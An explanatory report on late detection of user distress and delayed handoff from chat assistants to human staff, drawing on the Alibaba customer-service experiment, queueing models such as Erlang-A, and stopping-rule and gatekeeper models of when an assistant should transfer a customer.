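# Late detection of user distress and the cost of delayed handoff in deployed assistants

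## What is a handoff, and when is it late?

A handoff is the point at which an automated assistant passes a conversation to a person, who then takes responsibility for it. The assistant may be a menu-driven chatbot or a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write its own replies. Either kind will have conversations it cannot finish, because the user has an unusual problem, the assistant has misread the question, or the user turns out to be in danger. Someone or something then has to notice, decide that a person should step in, and find one who is free. These steps take time, during which the user is still talking to an assistant that is not helping.

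### The assistant in front of the staff

Operations researchers call the first server in a tiered service a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper either resolves the request or passes it to an expert, who usually costs more. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, built a model of gatekeeping after interviews at BlackBeltHelp, a firm that runs help desks for colleges and universities. In the model, a human gatekeeper works through a list of possible solutions and after each failure either tries the next one or transfers the customer. A human has a reason to transfer a hard case when a queue is building up, but a chatbot does not face this pressure because it can serve a virtually unlimited number of people at once.

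On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, a chatbot responds to the customer first, and a human agent can then continue in the same chat window (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026). *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform had about 38,000 service workers in 2024 for up to a million chats a day at busy times.

Firms often treat a conversation that never reaches a person as a success. They report a containment rate, which is the share of conversations that end this way, or a "deflection" rate. Microsoft's *Topic escalation analysis* describes the ideal goal as more deflection through fewer escalations to staff. A containment rate alone does not distinguish customers who got an answer from those who gave up.

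### What sets off a handoff

The simplest trigger for a handoff is a user asking for a person. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, a customer can type "talk to agent" at any point to start a built-in routine called Escalate. Escalate also runs when the assistant cannot match a message to any topic its builders prepared.

Builders can also write rules in advance, such as always sending certain topics to a person. Other rules depend on the number of failures. For example, one Microsoft bot brings in a live agent after two failed attempts to find out what the user wants. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) works with a policy that requires the assistant to escalate once the same intent has come up three times.

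In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on Taobao sales chats to label every utterance as normal or transferable. Besides emotional tone, it used repeated or mismatched answers and the difficulty of the wording. Four years later, Alibaba ran two monitors over the assistant that Wang and colleagues studied. One checked for language that signals frustration, and the other for requests drifting beyond what the assistant could handle. Human supervisors watched the same chats and could take over on their own judgement.

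In their matched sample of 11,069 supervised chats, alarms about the assistant's technical limits triggered a handoff in 44.1% of chats and emotional alarms in 8.6%. Supervisors stepped in before any alarm in 12.3%, and the remaining 35.0% never went to a person. Emotional alarms therefore triggered only about 13% of the handoffs, so spotting angry customers is a small part of deciding when to hand off, at least on a platform like this one.

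### Warm transfer, cold transfer, referral

In a warm transfer, the next agent receives the context, so the user doesn't have to start again as they would in a cold transfer. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. Dada and colleagues use a strict definition that requires the first agent to brief the second before leaving, and they say chatbots typically cannot do this.

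Software can pass on at least some of the context. Copilot Studio sends the receiving person the full conversation history, along with details such as the last topic, and Intercom's assistant Fin can attach an automatic summary. But *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that neither feature tests whether the person has understood what arrived. The transfer is still cold if nobody reads the transcript.

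A draft procedure from Cal OES, California's emergency-services office, describes a similar practice for 911 dispatchers who transfer a caller to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. The dispatcher tells the caller about the transfer, asks them to stay on the line, explains how to reach 988 if the connection drops and, where possible, gives the counsellor information about the caller.

A referral only tells the user where to find human help. Mazza and Levi count a reply as escalation if it connects the user with a human agent, so a phone number does not count. Products use the term more loosely. Copilot Studio's Escalate routine just shows a message unless the company has linked Copilot Studio to a system that its staff use. The builder can turn that message into a web link or instructions for sending an email. Microsoft also counts tickets and scheduled callbacks as ways to escalate. Two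 companies with the same escalation rate may therefore offer their customers very different kinds of help.

### Three conditions under one word

"Distress" can mean frustration with the service, emotional suffering, or a crisis with risk to life.

*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) uses the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz's 1989 definition of frustration as an emotional state that results when an obstacle prevents the satisfaction of a need. In a service chat, the obstacle is often the assistant. Paying the refund or finding the appointment removes the obstacle and, with it, the main cause of the frustration.

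Emotional suffering comes from the user's life. Someone who is grieving or chronically anxious may write to an assistant without having any complaint about the assistant, and a customer service worker can't fix the cause. Contact with another person may matter a great deal, though not necessarily within minutes.

Minutes matter in a crisis. The guide to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* defines imminent risk by a close connection in time between a person's present state and actions that could lead to their suicide. If nobody acts, the person is likely to be seriously harmed or die in the very near future. The guide separately defines an attempt in progress, in which the person has already acted.

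One user can be in all three conditions, for example when a bad refund chat makes a terrible day unbearable. But the conditions have different signals and need different people to take over. Swearing is fair evidence of frustration but weak evidence of suicide risk, which a user may express calmly or only hint at. A clerk who can release a payment is not usually trained to assess whether someone is safe.

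### Where the time goes

A handoff has five moments. The first is onset, when the conversation starts to fail or the user's state starts to worsen, whether or not anyone can see it. The next four are the first visible sign, the alarm, the decision to bring in a person, and that person's first reply. Detection delay is the time from onset to the alarm, and response delay is the time from the alarm to the person's first reply.

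In an invented example, a customer has returned shoes and a belt, but the shop has refunded only the shoes. The refund chat lasts ten turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the reply to it. The first two turns cover greetings and the order number. In turn 3 the customer asks where the rest of the money is, and the assistant replies that the refund went through, which is true of the shoes but doesn't answer the question. The customer rephrases in turn 4, asks again in turn 5, lists both items in turn 6, and gets the same reply each time. In turn 7 the customer sends a furious message, a sentiment monitor raises the alarm, and the assistant announces a transfer. A person replies in turn 8, four minutes after the alarm, and resolves the belt refund by turn 10.

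Onset is turn 3, so the detection delay is 7 − 3 = 4 turns. The response delay is 4 minutes. If each turn took about a minute, the customer waited about eight minutes from the error to the first human reply. A manager who measures from the alarm would count only four of those minutes.

The detection delay has two parts. Between turns 3 and 4, the customer had not yet reacted, so the error could not be detected from the customer's words alone, although checking the assistant's answer against the order record would have caught it immediately. Between turns 4 and 7, the customer's messages showed signs of the problem, but no alarm went off. A rule that goes off the third time a customer makes the same request would have caught it at turn 5, a delay of two turns. A rule that counts failures to recognise the request would never have gone off, because the software matched every message to a topic,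 even though it was the wrong one.

Real systems lose time at each of these steps. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues describe a user who works until 6 p.m. and a booking system that misses this constraint and offers the next free slot. The conversation is failing, though it contains no negative words. At Alibaba, emotional alarms tended to come late in a chat, after a lot of bad feeling had built up, while technical alarms and supervisors' own interventions came much earlier. Wang and colleagues also print a sample chat in which a customer paid 653, got 598 back, and was told by the assistant that there was no issue with the refund. A human worker eventually found that a service fee was missing from the refund, but the customer stayed polite throughout, so a monitor that looked only for anger might never have flagged the chat.

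In the customer-service system of *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), alarm signals only propose a transfer to a person. A separate fixed policy, which tracks clarifying questions and earlier requests for a person, determines whether the transfer goes ahead. This guards against transfers triggered by a single stray keyword, but it can also add turns before the handoff.

The last stretch depends on staffing. Workers in the Taobao experiment had about three chats open at once on average, so even a person already assigned to the conversation might have been typing to somebody else. (Wang and colleagues report an average "response delay" of 14.76 seconds, but they measure from any customer message to the next reply, by human or machine. It is not the wait for a person after an alarm.)

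A crisis may begin hours or weeks before the first message. 988 Lifeline counsellors must ask everyone about suicide without waiting for a visible sign, and the guide recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A detector can fail to flag a conversation that needed a person (a missed case) or flag one that didn't (a false alarm). Most detectors in effect score how likely a conversation is to need a person, and someone has to choose how high a score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless ones. Detection theory treats this trade-off formally, but a few results are enough to show it.

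Hernandez Caralt and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model, the same 555 customer conversations with two versions of the instructions, one of which included two worked examples. Without the examples, the model found 96% of the frustrated conversations, and 74% of its alarms were correct. With them, it found 66%, and 92% of its alarms were correct. For every 100 frustrated conversations, the version with examples missed 34 instead of 4, but raised about 6 false alarms instead of about 34. The keyword filter the company was using found 1% of the frustrated conversations and raised no false alarms.

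Changing the threshold on a given detector normally reduces one error and increases the other. A better detector can reduce both, and GPT-4o made fewer errors of both kinds than older sentiment-analysis models.

Staff capacity often determines the threshold for handoff. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 stored conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A language model read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the September 2025 batch, psychologists reviewed every conversation that was flagged at least once and that the product's own safety classifier had missed. They received 276 and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231. This was more than they could keep up with, so the December batch required at least three flags. They then received 68, of which 33 were false alarms. Confirmed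 cases also fell, from 45 to 35, though the batches came from different months and the higher threshold may not explain the whole drop. The change may have done little harm, since among the September conversations with only one or two flags, the psychologists found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis information.

When a condition is rare, many of a model's alarms can be false even if it makes few mistakes. In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, clinicians found 6 with suicidal or self-harm content. The model flagged all 6 and correctly passed 99.2% of the other 594, but the 5 it wrongly flagged made up almost half of its 11 alarms.

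The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the condition. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares a crisis flag to a smoke alarm, since a false alarm means someone takes a second look, while a missed case may lead to a death. Even so, the three language models in that work flagged 16.2%, 12.0% and 10.7% of the same material. The balance between false alarms and missed cases can also vary within a single product. The filter in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) produced 17 false alarms and 4 missed cases for suicide, but 3 false alarms and 10 missed cases for eating disorders. The stakes are closer to even in a sales chat, where Liu and colleagues weigh the strain that early handoffs put on scarce staff against the impatience and abandonment that late ones cause.

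None of these counts measures lateness. In the invented refund chat, the alarm came four turns after the error, but any count by whole conversation would still record it as a correct detection.

### When no staff stand behind the assistant

A contact centre has people who can take over, even if they are busy, but a general-purpose assistant usually has none. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests such assistants on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, and checks whether they point the user to suitable crisis services and other human support. Ash, though built for mental health, works similarly. When its classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach human help.

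These are referrals. Unless the provider has arranged something more, such as an alert to a relative or friend, the user has to make the next contact, possibly when they are least able to. The response delay lasts until they do, and the company that runs the assistant often never learns whether they did.

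## What does a late handoff cost in customer service?

In customer service, a company can measure much of the harm from a late handoff by recording how long the chat lasted, what rating the customer gave, and whether the customer came back about the same problem (a retrial). The best evidence on all three comes from Wang and colleagues' study of a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran on Taobao in August 2024.

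### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba randomly chose 647 customer-service workers and used their employee IDs to place 302 in a treatment group and 345 in a control group. For the first two weeks of August, all of them answered their chats themselves. On 15 August, the treated workers got an assistant built on a large language model. They supervised it while it handled chats about standardised problems, and they answered all other chats themselves. The control workers carried on as before until the experiment ended on 31 August. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) concerned problems that Alibaba considered suitable for the assistant.

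In the suitable chats, the assistant lowered ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale and shortened the average chat by about 15%. Retrials rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, although a second analysis by hour instead of by day found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. In the treated workers' other chats, ratings rose by 0.09 points, probably because workers switched away from these chats less often. Across all chats, neither ratings nor retrials changed measurably.

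These figures show what happens when a company introduces a supervised assistant. To study the handoffs, Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 supervised chats with a similar chat that a control worker handled from start to finish. They matched chats on the customer's history, the worker's past performance, the type of problem, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. The table groups the supervised chats by what triggered the handoff, if anything, and shows how each group differed from its matched chats.

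| Trigger for the handoff | Supervised chats | Duration | Retrial rate (percentage points) | Rating (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alarm | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Emotional alarm | 954 | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Supervisor's own decision | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 (could be chance) | −0.86 |

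The durations differ from the percentages that Wang and colleagues print because they read the regression coefficients as percentages, which is nearly right for small values but not for large ones. Their regression predicts the natural logarithm of duration, so a coefficient of b multiplies duration by e^b. For emotional alarms, the coefficient is 0.408 and e^0.408 = 1.50, so these chats lasted 50% longer, not 40.8%. For chats without a handoff, e^−0.646 = 0.52, so these chats were 48% shorter, not 64.6%.

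The average chat in the experiment lasted 462 seconds, or just under eight minutes, so an extra 50% is almost four minutes of the customer's time. It isn't four minutes of staff time, because the duration includes the assistant's part of the chat.

### Is lateness to blame?

Wang and colleagues argue that timing explains much of this pattern, because emotional alarms came later than the other triggers, when the conversation was harder to rescue. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of timing. Alibaba randomised only which workers had the assistant, and the timing of handoffs depended on alarms and supervisors.

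The matching can't fully correct for this because it used only what was known at the start of a chat. Suppose two customers open with the same polite question about a refund. One refund needs a single click, while the other is stuck with a bank for two weeks, and that customer will probably become angry whoever answers. If the assistant handles the second chat, it sets off an emotional alarm. Its match in the control group could easily be the first chat, because both opened the same way. The emotional group is therefore limited to chats that went wrong, while its comparison group can also include similar openings that led to easy chats. Some of the 6-point rise in retrials would appear even if the timing of the handoff made no difference.

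The supervisors' results have a similar problem. A supervisor who can choose when to step in may pick chats that look easy to fix, which would lower retrials even if acting early had no benefit. An alarm that detects anger can't go off until the customer shows some, so late handoffs and anger tend to occur together.

Ratings are a poor measure of the harm from late handoffs, because they fell almost as much in chats with no handoff (0.86 points) as after emotional alarms (0.93 points). The difference of 0.07 points is much smaller than its standard error of about 0.2, assuming the two estimates are independent. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers were reacting to the assistant's style of communication, since chats without a handoff led to no more retrials than human ones. Only 17% of customers in the whole experiment left a rating, and they may not be typical.

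Retrial data is available for every chat and separates the groups better. The change in the retrial rate was 6.6 points worse after emotional alarms than in chats without a handoff, and 9.2 points worse than after supervisors' own decisions. Both gaps are about three standard errors. Retrials are still an imperfect sign of failure, because 43% of all chats in the experiment led to one within seven days, and some of those customers may only have wanted an update. The measure also misses customers who give up for good.

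The experiment shows that chats ending in an emotional alarm are expensive. Repeat contacts are the best evidence that these customers left with their problem unsolved. It is still unknown how much an earlier handoff would have saved.

### Did the workers give up?

Wang and colleagues also propose that late handoffs go badly because workers stop trying. They cite learned helplessness, the psychological theory that people reduce their effort after learning that it makes no difference. A worker who takes over a chat with a furious customer may decide that nothing they do will help.

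Some evidence supports this. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional alarm and 10.0 after a technical one. A language model graded the messages and rated 44% of workers as proactive after emotional alarms, compared with 58% after technical ones. It also scored workers somewhat lower on seeking information and offering solutions after emotional alarms, but about the same on empathy.

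Workers took part in 43% of the rounds in chats with an emotional alarm and 65% in chats with a technical alarm, where a round is one exchange between the customer and whoever is answering. A worker who takes over later has a smaller share even when they do the same amount of work. Workers contributed nearly the same number of rounds in both groups, 5.1 after emotional alarms and 5.5 after technical ones. Dividing these by the shares gives rough totals of 12 and 8 rounds, so the assistant had used about seven rounds before an emotional handoff and three before a technical one.

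Reply times hardly differed either, at 21.0 seconds after emotional alarms and 20.0 seconds after technical ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The drop in proactivity is harder to dismiss, but it has other possible explanations. A worker who arrives in round eight may have fewer questions left to ask. Alibaba also paid these workers per chat, which gave them a reason to keep any takeover short. They seem to have done slightly less after emotional alarms, but not to have given up.

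### How anger slows people down

Customers' anger affects staff even when no assistant is involved. In *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?*, Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2021) introduced the term emotional load for the demands that customers' emotions place on service workers. The full study, part of Altman's doctoral thesis, *Emotional Load in Service Systems* (2021), covers 141,654 chats between customers and human agents at a transportation company from March 2016 to April 2017. Software scored the emotion in each customer message on a scale from −4 to +4.

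The researchers compared messages within the same conversation, where the agent and the problem stay the same. Comparing angry customers with calm ones would be misleading, because a hard problem both annoys the customer and takes longer to solve. When a customer's message was one point more negative, the agent took about a fifth longer to reply. Extra typing explains little of the delay, since agents wrote only 4.3% more words in answer to a negative message than to a neutral one. The researchers had no record of what else the agents were doing, such as searching the company's files or working out how to phrase an apology.

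Conversations with negative customers also needed more turns. Altman multiplies the average reply time by the average number of turns and gets 15.7 minutes for a negative customer, 11.1 for a neutral one and 7.6 for a positive one. Agents had an average of 2.33 chats open at once, so one agent could serve 12.6 neutral customers an hour, compared with 8.9 negative ones.

These totals are less certain than the effect on reply times. The number of turns can only be compared between different conversations, and the main control for difficulty is the length of the customer's first message. Part of the gap between 11.1 and 15.7 minutes may come from angry customers having harder problems.

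Slow replies also make customers more negative, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. Doubling the reply time worsens the customer's emotion score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in one model, and by about half a standard deviation in another that also accounts for the length of the agent's message and the number of turns so far. Yom-Tov and Rafaeli (2022), in *Integrating Emotional Load into Service Operations*, describe the result as a vicious cycle in which waiting upsets customers and upset customers slow down the agents.

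This is a reason to expect a late handoff to take more staff time, if the customer arrives angry but would have been calm after an early handoff. The Alibaba data don't clearly confirm it. Workers there didn't spend more rounds on customers after emotional alarms, but many of those customers came back within the week, so some of the work may have moved to the next chat.

### The queue behind the angry customer

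Extra staff time also affects customers who had nothing to do with the failed chat. The basic quantity is the offered load, the average number of workers that the incoming work would keep busy if nobody had to wait. Yom-Tov and Rafaeli give the formula R = λ × E[S], where λ is the customer arrival rate and E[S] is the average service time. If one handoff arrives each minute and each takes ten minutes of work, the offered load is 10 workers.

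Ten workers would not be enough, because customers don't arrive at even intervals. Several may arrive in the same minute and form a queue, and the workers can't use earlier quiet minutes to get ahead. For a long time, planners usually accounted for this with a model called Erlang C. Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2002) point out in *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers* that this model leaves out customers who give up waiting. The simplest model that includes them is Erlang-A, the subject of Mandelbaum and Zeltyn's *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* (2005).

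Erlang-A has four ingredients:

- Customers arrive at random, at an average rate λ.
- Each of N workers serves one customer at a time, in order of arrival, and finishes at an average rate μ, so the average handling time is 1/μ.
- Each waiting customer leaves at an average rate θ, so the average patience is 1/θ.
- Handling times and patience both follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and very long ones are rare.

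If k customers are present and k is no larger than N, all of them are being served and they depart at rate kμ. If k is larger than N, the workers finish Nμ customers per minute and another (k − N)θ per minute give up. In the long run, the number present rises from k − 1 to k as often as it falls back, so λ times the probability of k − 1 customers equals the departure rate at k times the probability of k customers. This equation gives each probability from the one before it, and Garnett, Reiman and Zeltyn write out the full solution in *Designing a Telephone Call Center with Impatient Customers*. The average queue length can be calculated from the probabilities, and dividing it by λ gives the average wait. Multiplying that wait by θ gives the share of customers who leave before being served.

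### A staffing example

In an invented example, each of 12 support workers handles only handoffs, one at a time. An assistant passes them 60 customers an hour, and customers are willing to wait ten minutes on average. An early handoff takes ten minutes of a worker's time and a late one takes 14. That ratio is close to the one Altman found between neutral and negative customers, though the example would work with any figures.

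If every handoff is early, the offered load is 10. If half are late, the average handling time rises to 12 minutes and the offered load rises to 12. The table gives the Erlang-A results, assuming that the handling times in each table row follow a single exponential distribution.

| Handoffs | Workers | Offered load | Average wait | Customers who leave first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All early | 12 | 10 | 32 seconds | 5% |
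| Half late | 12 | 12 | 72 seconds | 12% |
| Half late | 14 | 12 | 34 seconds | 6% |

The work grows by 20%, but the average wait more than doubles. Customers join a single queue, so those with early handoffs wait as long as those with late ones. Detection delay for some customers therefore adds to the response delay for others. The queue in the second row stays finite only because some people leave before being served. Erlang C, which ignores abandonment, would predict a queue that grows forever.

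Two more workers bring the wait almost back to where it was. This fits a common planning rule called square-root staffing, which sets the number of workers at the offered load plus a margin proportional to the square root of that load. For a load of 10, twelve workers is 10 + 0.63 × √10. For a load of 12, the same multiplier gives 12 + 0.63 × √12, or about 14.2 workers.

Retrials also add to the load. If 6 more of every 100 late customers write again, as in Alibaba's emotional group, the 30 late handoffs an hour produce 1.8 extra contacts. At 12 minutes each, these take about a third of one worker's time. Longer handling times add much more to the load in this example, but no staffing table includes the customer's effort in making a second attempt.

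Telling staff to work faster to clear the longer queue may relieve congestion now but create more rework later, according to *When to Use Speedup* (Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar, 2014), a study of services in which customers can return.

The alternative is to hand off sooner, but that causes more false alarms. In the example, a load of 12 corresponds to 72 early handoffs an hour, so making every handoff early would save staff time only if it added fewer than 12 handoffs an hour to the original 60. At Alibaba, 35% of the supervised chats ended without a person and without a detectable rise in retrials, so handing off sooner could send staff many chats that didn't need them. Whether one more attempt by the assistant is worth the risk is a separate decision.

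In a similar exercise with the transportation company's data, Altman estimated that the company would need 4.4% more agents if 10% of messages turned from neutral to negative. In a simulation based on Erlang-A, keeping the same number of agents added two minutes of waiting and raised the probability of abandonment by 2%.

### When waiting itself creates work

The staffing example assumes that customers need the same amount of help however long they wait. If waiting makes them take longer to help, each agent serves fewer customers an hour, which can make the queue longer still.

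The most detailed evidence on the effects of delay comes from hospitals. *The Impact of Delays on Service Times in the Intensive Care Unit* (Chan, Farias and Escobar, 2017) examined whether patients who waited longer for an intensive-care bed then needed it for longer. The researchers used the records of 57,063 patients who entered hospital through an emergency department, 5,996 of whom went to intensive care. Doctors tend to admit the sickest patients first, and these patients also stay longest, which can make waiting look harmless or even helpful. To avoid this bias, the researchers used delays that arose because the unit happened to be more than 80% full.

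Longer waits went with longer stays in three of ten patient groups. Each extra hour of waiting went with a stay about 12% longer for vascular patients, 38% longer for patients with fluid and blood disorders, and 47% longer for kidney patients. These percentages are again converted from logarithms; the paper gives a range of 11% to 38%. Six groups showed no clear effect, and the tenth, cancer, had too few patients for an estimate. The three groups with longer stays included only 580 intensive-care patients in total, and the vascular result was weak. The effect is probably real for some conditions, but it's far from universal.

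Even so, it can make a staffing plan fall short. Chan and colleagues imagine a unit that receives ten kidney patients a day, each staying an average of 60.67 hours. The offered load is 10 × 60.67 / 24 = 25.3, so 26 beds would keep the queue from growing without limit. Under a standard model, the unit needs 33 beds if no more than 5% of patients should wait over six hours. But if delay lengthens a stay by 38%, patients who wait during a burst of arrivals then occupy their beds for longer, and the next arrivals have to wait too. Once everyone is waiting, the load is 34.9 and the unit needs at least 35 beds to keep up. In the researchers' simulation, the unit needed 37 beds to meet the original target.

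The hospital percentages don't carry over to a contact centre, because patients get sicker while they wait and customers at most get angrier, but the pattern may. *Staffing Service Systems with Load Dependent Service Rate*, a conference talk, presents data from a call centre where service slowed down as the queue grew. Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov (2015), in *Service Systems with Slowdowns*, added this effect to the Erlang-A queueing model. When service slows only a little under load, the manager can use the square-root staffing rule with a somewhat larger margin. When it slows a lot, the system becomes bistable, meaning that with the same staff and the same average demand it switches at random between a state where customers get quick service and one where most wait and many leave. Dong and colleagues propose limiting admissions to keep the system out of the second state.

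A mild version of this would affect the support team of 12 if each customer who had to queue needed two more minutes of a worker's time, because the conversation began with a complaint about the wait. By a rough calculation, the average wait would rise from 32 to 43 seconds when all handoffs are early, and from 72 to 98 seconds when half are late. In the second case, 16% of customers would leave before anyone replied. Late handoffs would then add 55 seconds to the average wait instead of 40.

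When waiting can make customers take longer to serve, it also matters whom staff serve first. Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian (2025) study this problem for services with several types of customer in *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown*. A contact centre that passes angry and calm customers to the same team faces a version of it, and serving people in order of arrival may not be the best policy.

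## When should an assistant stop trying and bring in a person?

After a failed answer, an assistant can try again or hand the customer to a person. Another attempt may solve the problem without using staff time, but if it fails, the customer has waited longer for a person they needed anyway. This is a stopping problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between spending more time on another try and giving up, and each failure changes the odds that the next try will work.

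### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can solve 70% of the problems that customers bring. It can't solve the other 30%, perhaps because they need a permission that only staff have. Each attempt at a solvable problem works with probability 0.6, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The assistant can't tell in advance which problems are solvable.

If 70 of 100 customers have a problem the assistant can solve, and each attempt at such a problem works 60% of the time, the first attempt helps 0.6 × 70 = 42 customers. Of the 58 who remain, 28 have a problem it can solve and 30 don't, so the chance that a second attempt works is 0.6 × 28/58 = 0.29. Each failure makes it more likely that the assistant can't solve the problem, so the chance that the next attempt works keeps falling.

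Suppose the benefit of a success is five times the loss from making an attempt. If that loss is 1 unit, the attempt's expected benefit is five times its chance of working.

| Failures so far | Customers still without an answer | Chance that the next attempt works | Expected benefit of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.42 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 58 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 41 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 34 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

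A second attempt is worth making but a third is not, so the assistant should stop after two failures. The chance of success never recovers, so if the third attempt isn't worth making, no later one is either. The assistant therefore only has to consider the next attempt when deciding whether to stop.

Of the 41 customers the assistant then hands over, 11 have a problem it could still have solved. Those 11 handoffs look premature in hindsight, but the assistant can't identify them in advance. A third attempt for all 41 customers would lose 41 units and gain 34 from about seven successes.

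The right number of attempts depends on the type of problem. By the same calculation, an assistant should stop after four failures if it can solve 90% of password problems, but after one if it can solve only half of billing disputes. A company that sets a single limit for every topic will hand off some problems too late and others too early.

The attempts also have to differ from each other. In the refund chat in the first section, the assistant kept sending the same reply. Repeating an answer that has just failed has almost no chance of working, so there was no reason to wait for a second or third failure.

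### Who pays for another attempt?

The example gives every attempt the same cost, but failures may frustrate the customer and raise the cost of each further attempt. If the second attempt costs 1.5 units instead of 1, its cost exceeds its expected benefit of 1.45, and the assistant should hand over after the first failure. The 50% increase is illustrative, but any increase above 45% gives the same result.

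A shortage of staff is a reason to keep trying, because solving the problem without a person is worth more when the queue is long. If a success is worth seven times the cost of an attempt, the third attempt has an expected benefit of 1.14 times its cost, so the assistant should make it. In principle, software could avoid part of this dilemma by putting the customer in the queue and continuing to try while they wait.

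A company that counts only its computing costs will get a very different answer. If an attempt costs a thousandth of what a success is worth, the assistant should keep trying until eight attempts have failed. The 30 customers whose problems it can't solve would have to sit through all eight.

This kind of calculation applies only to service problems. When a user may be at risk of suicide, another failed attempt by the assistant to help could lead to their death, and nobody should weigh that risk against a few minutes of staff time.

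### The gatekeeper model

The model by Dada and colleagues covers more of what a real help desk has to consider. The gatekeeper works down a list of solutions. Solution s takes time τ<sub>s</sub> and works with probability ρ<sub>s</sub> if all the earlier ones have failed. After each failure, the gatekeeper can continue down the list, make a warm transfer or make a cold one. A warm transfer takes up the gatekeeper's time, because they have to wait for a free expert and then brief them. A cold transfer frees the gatekeeper at once, but the expert needs longer, which costs the firm more.

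Congestion matters on both sides of the gatekeeper. In each period, a new customer arrives with probability q and an expert is free with probability a. The basic version has no waiting room, so if the gatekeeper is busy when a customer arrives, the customer leaves and the firm loses the revenue. Before choosing, the gatekeeper can see whether a customer has just arrived and whether an expert is free.

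The choice between a warm and a cold transfer depends on what the gatekeeper's time is worth. Suppose the next customer is always ready, a briefing takes three minutes and saves $4 of expert time, and each minute of the gatekeeper's time earns the firm $1. If an expert is free, a warm transfer costs $3 of the gatekeeper's time and saves $4, so it is better. If no expert is free and the average wait is two minutes, a warm transfer costs $5, so a cold one is better. A firm that earns a lot per minute will therefore tend to make cold transfers when everyone is busiest, even though customers prefer warm ones.

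A rule for what to do after a failure picks one of three options for each of the four combinations of arriving customer and available expert, which makes 81 possible rules. Dada and colleagues prove that for any given set of costs and probabilities, at most four of these can be part of the best policy.

Firms can often simplify further with a threshold rule, which sets a number of failures for each level of congestion and always transfers at or above that number. In the worked example, such a rule is optimal because every failure lowers the chance of success. In the gatekeeper model, it can be suboptimal because the last solution on the list always works. Suppose the second solution is slow and unlikely to help, but the third is quick and certain. It might be best to transfer after the first failure, but a gatekeeper who has already tried the second solution without success should try the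 third.

Such cases matter little. Dada and colleagues generated 1.2 million random sets of costs and probabilities for each list length from three to six solutions. A threshold rule was optimal in more than 95% of them, and on average it came within 0.006% of the best possible profit. They also prove that a threshold rule is guaranteed to be optimal under a condition that depends on the durations, the success probabilities and the level of congestion, but not on wages or prices.

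Another version had two possible solutions, cold transfers only, and a waiting room for six customers. In that version, transferring after a failure whenever at least three customers were waiting earned nearly as much as the best policy at every arrival rate. A human gatekeeper could follow that rule without doing any mathematics.

In the model, a chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so it should try every solution its developers have programmed and then make a cold transfer, as in the eight-attempt result. The model's customers dislike spending time with the chatbot, but this affects only whether they choose it over a human agent, not how long it keeps trying. A firm whose customers have to start with the chatbot should also consider their time and patience when deciding how many attempts the chatbot should make.

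The same model shows how a chatbot can improve the service that human staff give. In one numerical example, a firm without a chatbot did best with three human gatekeepers who transferred every customer after one failure, and earned 1.70 per period. With a chatbot that solved about 30% of its requests, the firm did best with two gatekeepers who never transferred anyone, and earned 2.82. The chatbot took enough work off the staff that they could keep working on the remaining problems instead of transferring them.

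### Penalties make people transfer too little

Managers often try to control transfers with targets and bonuses. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a US bank where individual call-centre agents transferred between 3.8% and 36.9% of calls about access to online banking. In April 2018, the bank introduced a scorecard that linked bonuses and shift assignments partly to transfer decisions. The median transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before to 8.9% in the six months after.

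The bank's data can't show whether 8.9% was too low, so Hathaway and colleagues ran an experiment in which online participants played the gatekeeper. The first attempt took 10 units of time and solved half of the requests. If it failed, the participant could transfer the request or make a second attempt, which always worked but took longer. Each solved request earned 100 points. Some participants lost 10 points for each transfer, and others lost none.

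The penalty reduces the points earned by transferring, so participants should transfer less. To find out whether they overreacted, the researchers compared groups in which transferring had the same advantage. In one group without a penalty, the second attempt took 25 units of time. Always transferring earned 50/10 = 5 points per unit of time, and never transferring earned 100/(10 + 0.5 × 25) = 4.44. In a group with the penalty, the second attempt took 30 units, so always transferring earned 4.5 points per unit of time and never transferring earned 4. Always transferring earned 12.5% more than never transferring in both groups, but participants transferred 65% of unsolved requests without the penalty and 55% with it.

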